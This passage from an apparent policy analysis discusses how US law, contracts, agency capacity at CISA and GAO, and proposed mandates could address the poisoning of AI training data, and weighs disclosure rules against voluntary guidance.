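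The parallel with hashes is fairly close. Suppose a developer downloads an image dataset that comes with hashes, leaves the check switched off because most people do, and trains on pictures that an attacker has swapped in. An injured customer could cite the 2025 guidance, which tells developers to verify the hashes. The developer could reply that the check would also have thrown out much harmless data, and that the agencies hedge much of their advice with phrases like "where feasible". The customer would still have to prove that the swapped pictures caused the harm. Either side could win, but the guidance makes it harder for the developer to claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

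A buyer can enforce guidance more directly by copying it into a contract. If the supplier then doesn't comply, the buyer can usually demand compensation or end the contract. Usually only the parties to the contract can enforce it, though. If a hospital's supplier skips the promised checks, the hospital has a claim under the contract but its patients generally don't.

A developer can also be liable for false statements. Under the federal False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government payment can owe three times the government's losses, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Liability can therefore depend on how an attestation is worded. A vendor that signs "this dataset contains no poisoned material" without checking may well be reckless, while "we know of no poisoned material," which is close to the wording the allied agencies suggest, is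 probably true. The falsehood must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay, which is hard to show if the agency never asked about training data. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims to consumers.

All of these routes depend on someone discovering the poisoning and tracing it to its source. They give careful companies a reason to keep good records, but they also give careless companies some reason not to investigate closely.

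### Do the agencies have the staff to check?

CISA helped write the 2025 guidance but has since lost about a third of its workforce. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) puts the departures at around 1,000 people. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that Congress cut the agency's budget by around $300 million and that the White House has proposed further cuts.

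In late August, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to operators of critical infrastructure, calling the assessments redundant. One former policy official told McKay about local water utilities with 12 employees, where one person does cybersecurity in their spare time. The guidance is intended for people like this, but they are very unlikely to question an AI vendor about provenance records without help.

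CISA also seems to have no visible role in the administration's main project on AI security. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. The next day, Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent. A month later the agency was still missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts warned that the group could struggle without it (Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

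CISA may regain some of its lost capacity. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reports that the agency has begun a year-long review of its capabilities and that its acting director says hundreds of new staff will join soon. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting the AI industry. But CISA mostly advises, so even full staffing wouldn't by itself give anyone the power to inspect a developer's data.

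The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a broad assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), on 20 November. Its summary doesn't mention data poisoning, and none of the 16 policy options there refers to training data. The summary focuses on attackers and defenders who use AI as a tool. Some options could help indirectly, such as harmonising security requirements, taking a risk-based approach to buying AI, and strengthening the AI expertise of security staff. The experts GAO consulted also complained that regulation is fragmented, as the table above shows.

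According to MLex's *US GAO releases report on generative AI training, development, deployment considerations*, an earlier GAO study found that foundation models are especially vulnerable to poisoning when developers scrape their data from public sources. In a review of federal AI purchases, GAO also found that agencies were missing chances to apply good contract terms, such as terms on testing. This is a serious weakness because each agency has to think of the right questions itself.

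Shen and colleagues doubt that existing privacy and consumer agencies could investigate misleading claims about data, because they have few or no AI experts. They compare this with American food labeling, where regulators employ plenty of scientists. Even so, 48% of products in random samples from 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the regulators later stopped sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training sets are harder to check than food, because a regulator can't simply buy one and send it to a laboratory.

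### The dispute over mandates

The Atlantic Council report *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) argues for starting with what organisations already know how to do. Sherman says policymakers keep focusing on one kind of data at a time. Around 2018, US policymakers focused mostly on how much training data a country had, and more recently they have focused on model weights. He wants policy to cover seven components together: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software that connect models to other programs.

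The state frontier laws illustrate his concern, since they protect weights but leave out training data. He proposes that organisations first match each component to existing standards, such as SP 800-53, because many still haven't put those basic measures in place. He doesn't propose a new statute for each component. He also says organisations should "know their supplier", much as banks have to know their customers. For example, if a university website offers a dataset, a developer should find out whether the university made it or whether strangers can upload files there. He adds that inconsistent national rules could create unintended barriers for small companies.

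This advice is sensible for most threats to AI data, but Sherman treats poisoning and backdoors as exceptions and refers organisations to new research on filtering and testing. His argument supports doing the basics first, but it can't show that they are enough.

Supporters of mandates can point out that the image hashes went unused when checking them was optional. Competition may not fix this because, as Shen and colleagues note, nearly all large developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, which leaves customers few alternatives.

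Opponents reply that mandatory paperwork can make information worse. When American law began to require allergen labels to list sesame, more products listed it, partly because companies ran little risk by over-reporting it. A developer that had to list its sources could similarly name thousands of websites, which would make the list useless for finding a poisoned one. Inspectors who spend their time on such lists have less time for serious violations.

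Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone would check compliance. Shen and colleagues, who support transparency in principle, think a disclosure law should put one agency in charge, give it enough resources, and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They judge that AB 2013 does none of these. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do better by the same test because they designate a supervisor and allow substantial fines, although the AI Office would still need people who can examine a training set of several trillion tokens.
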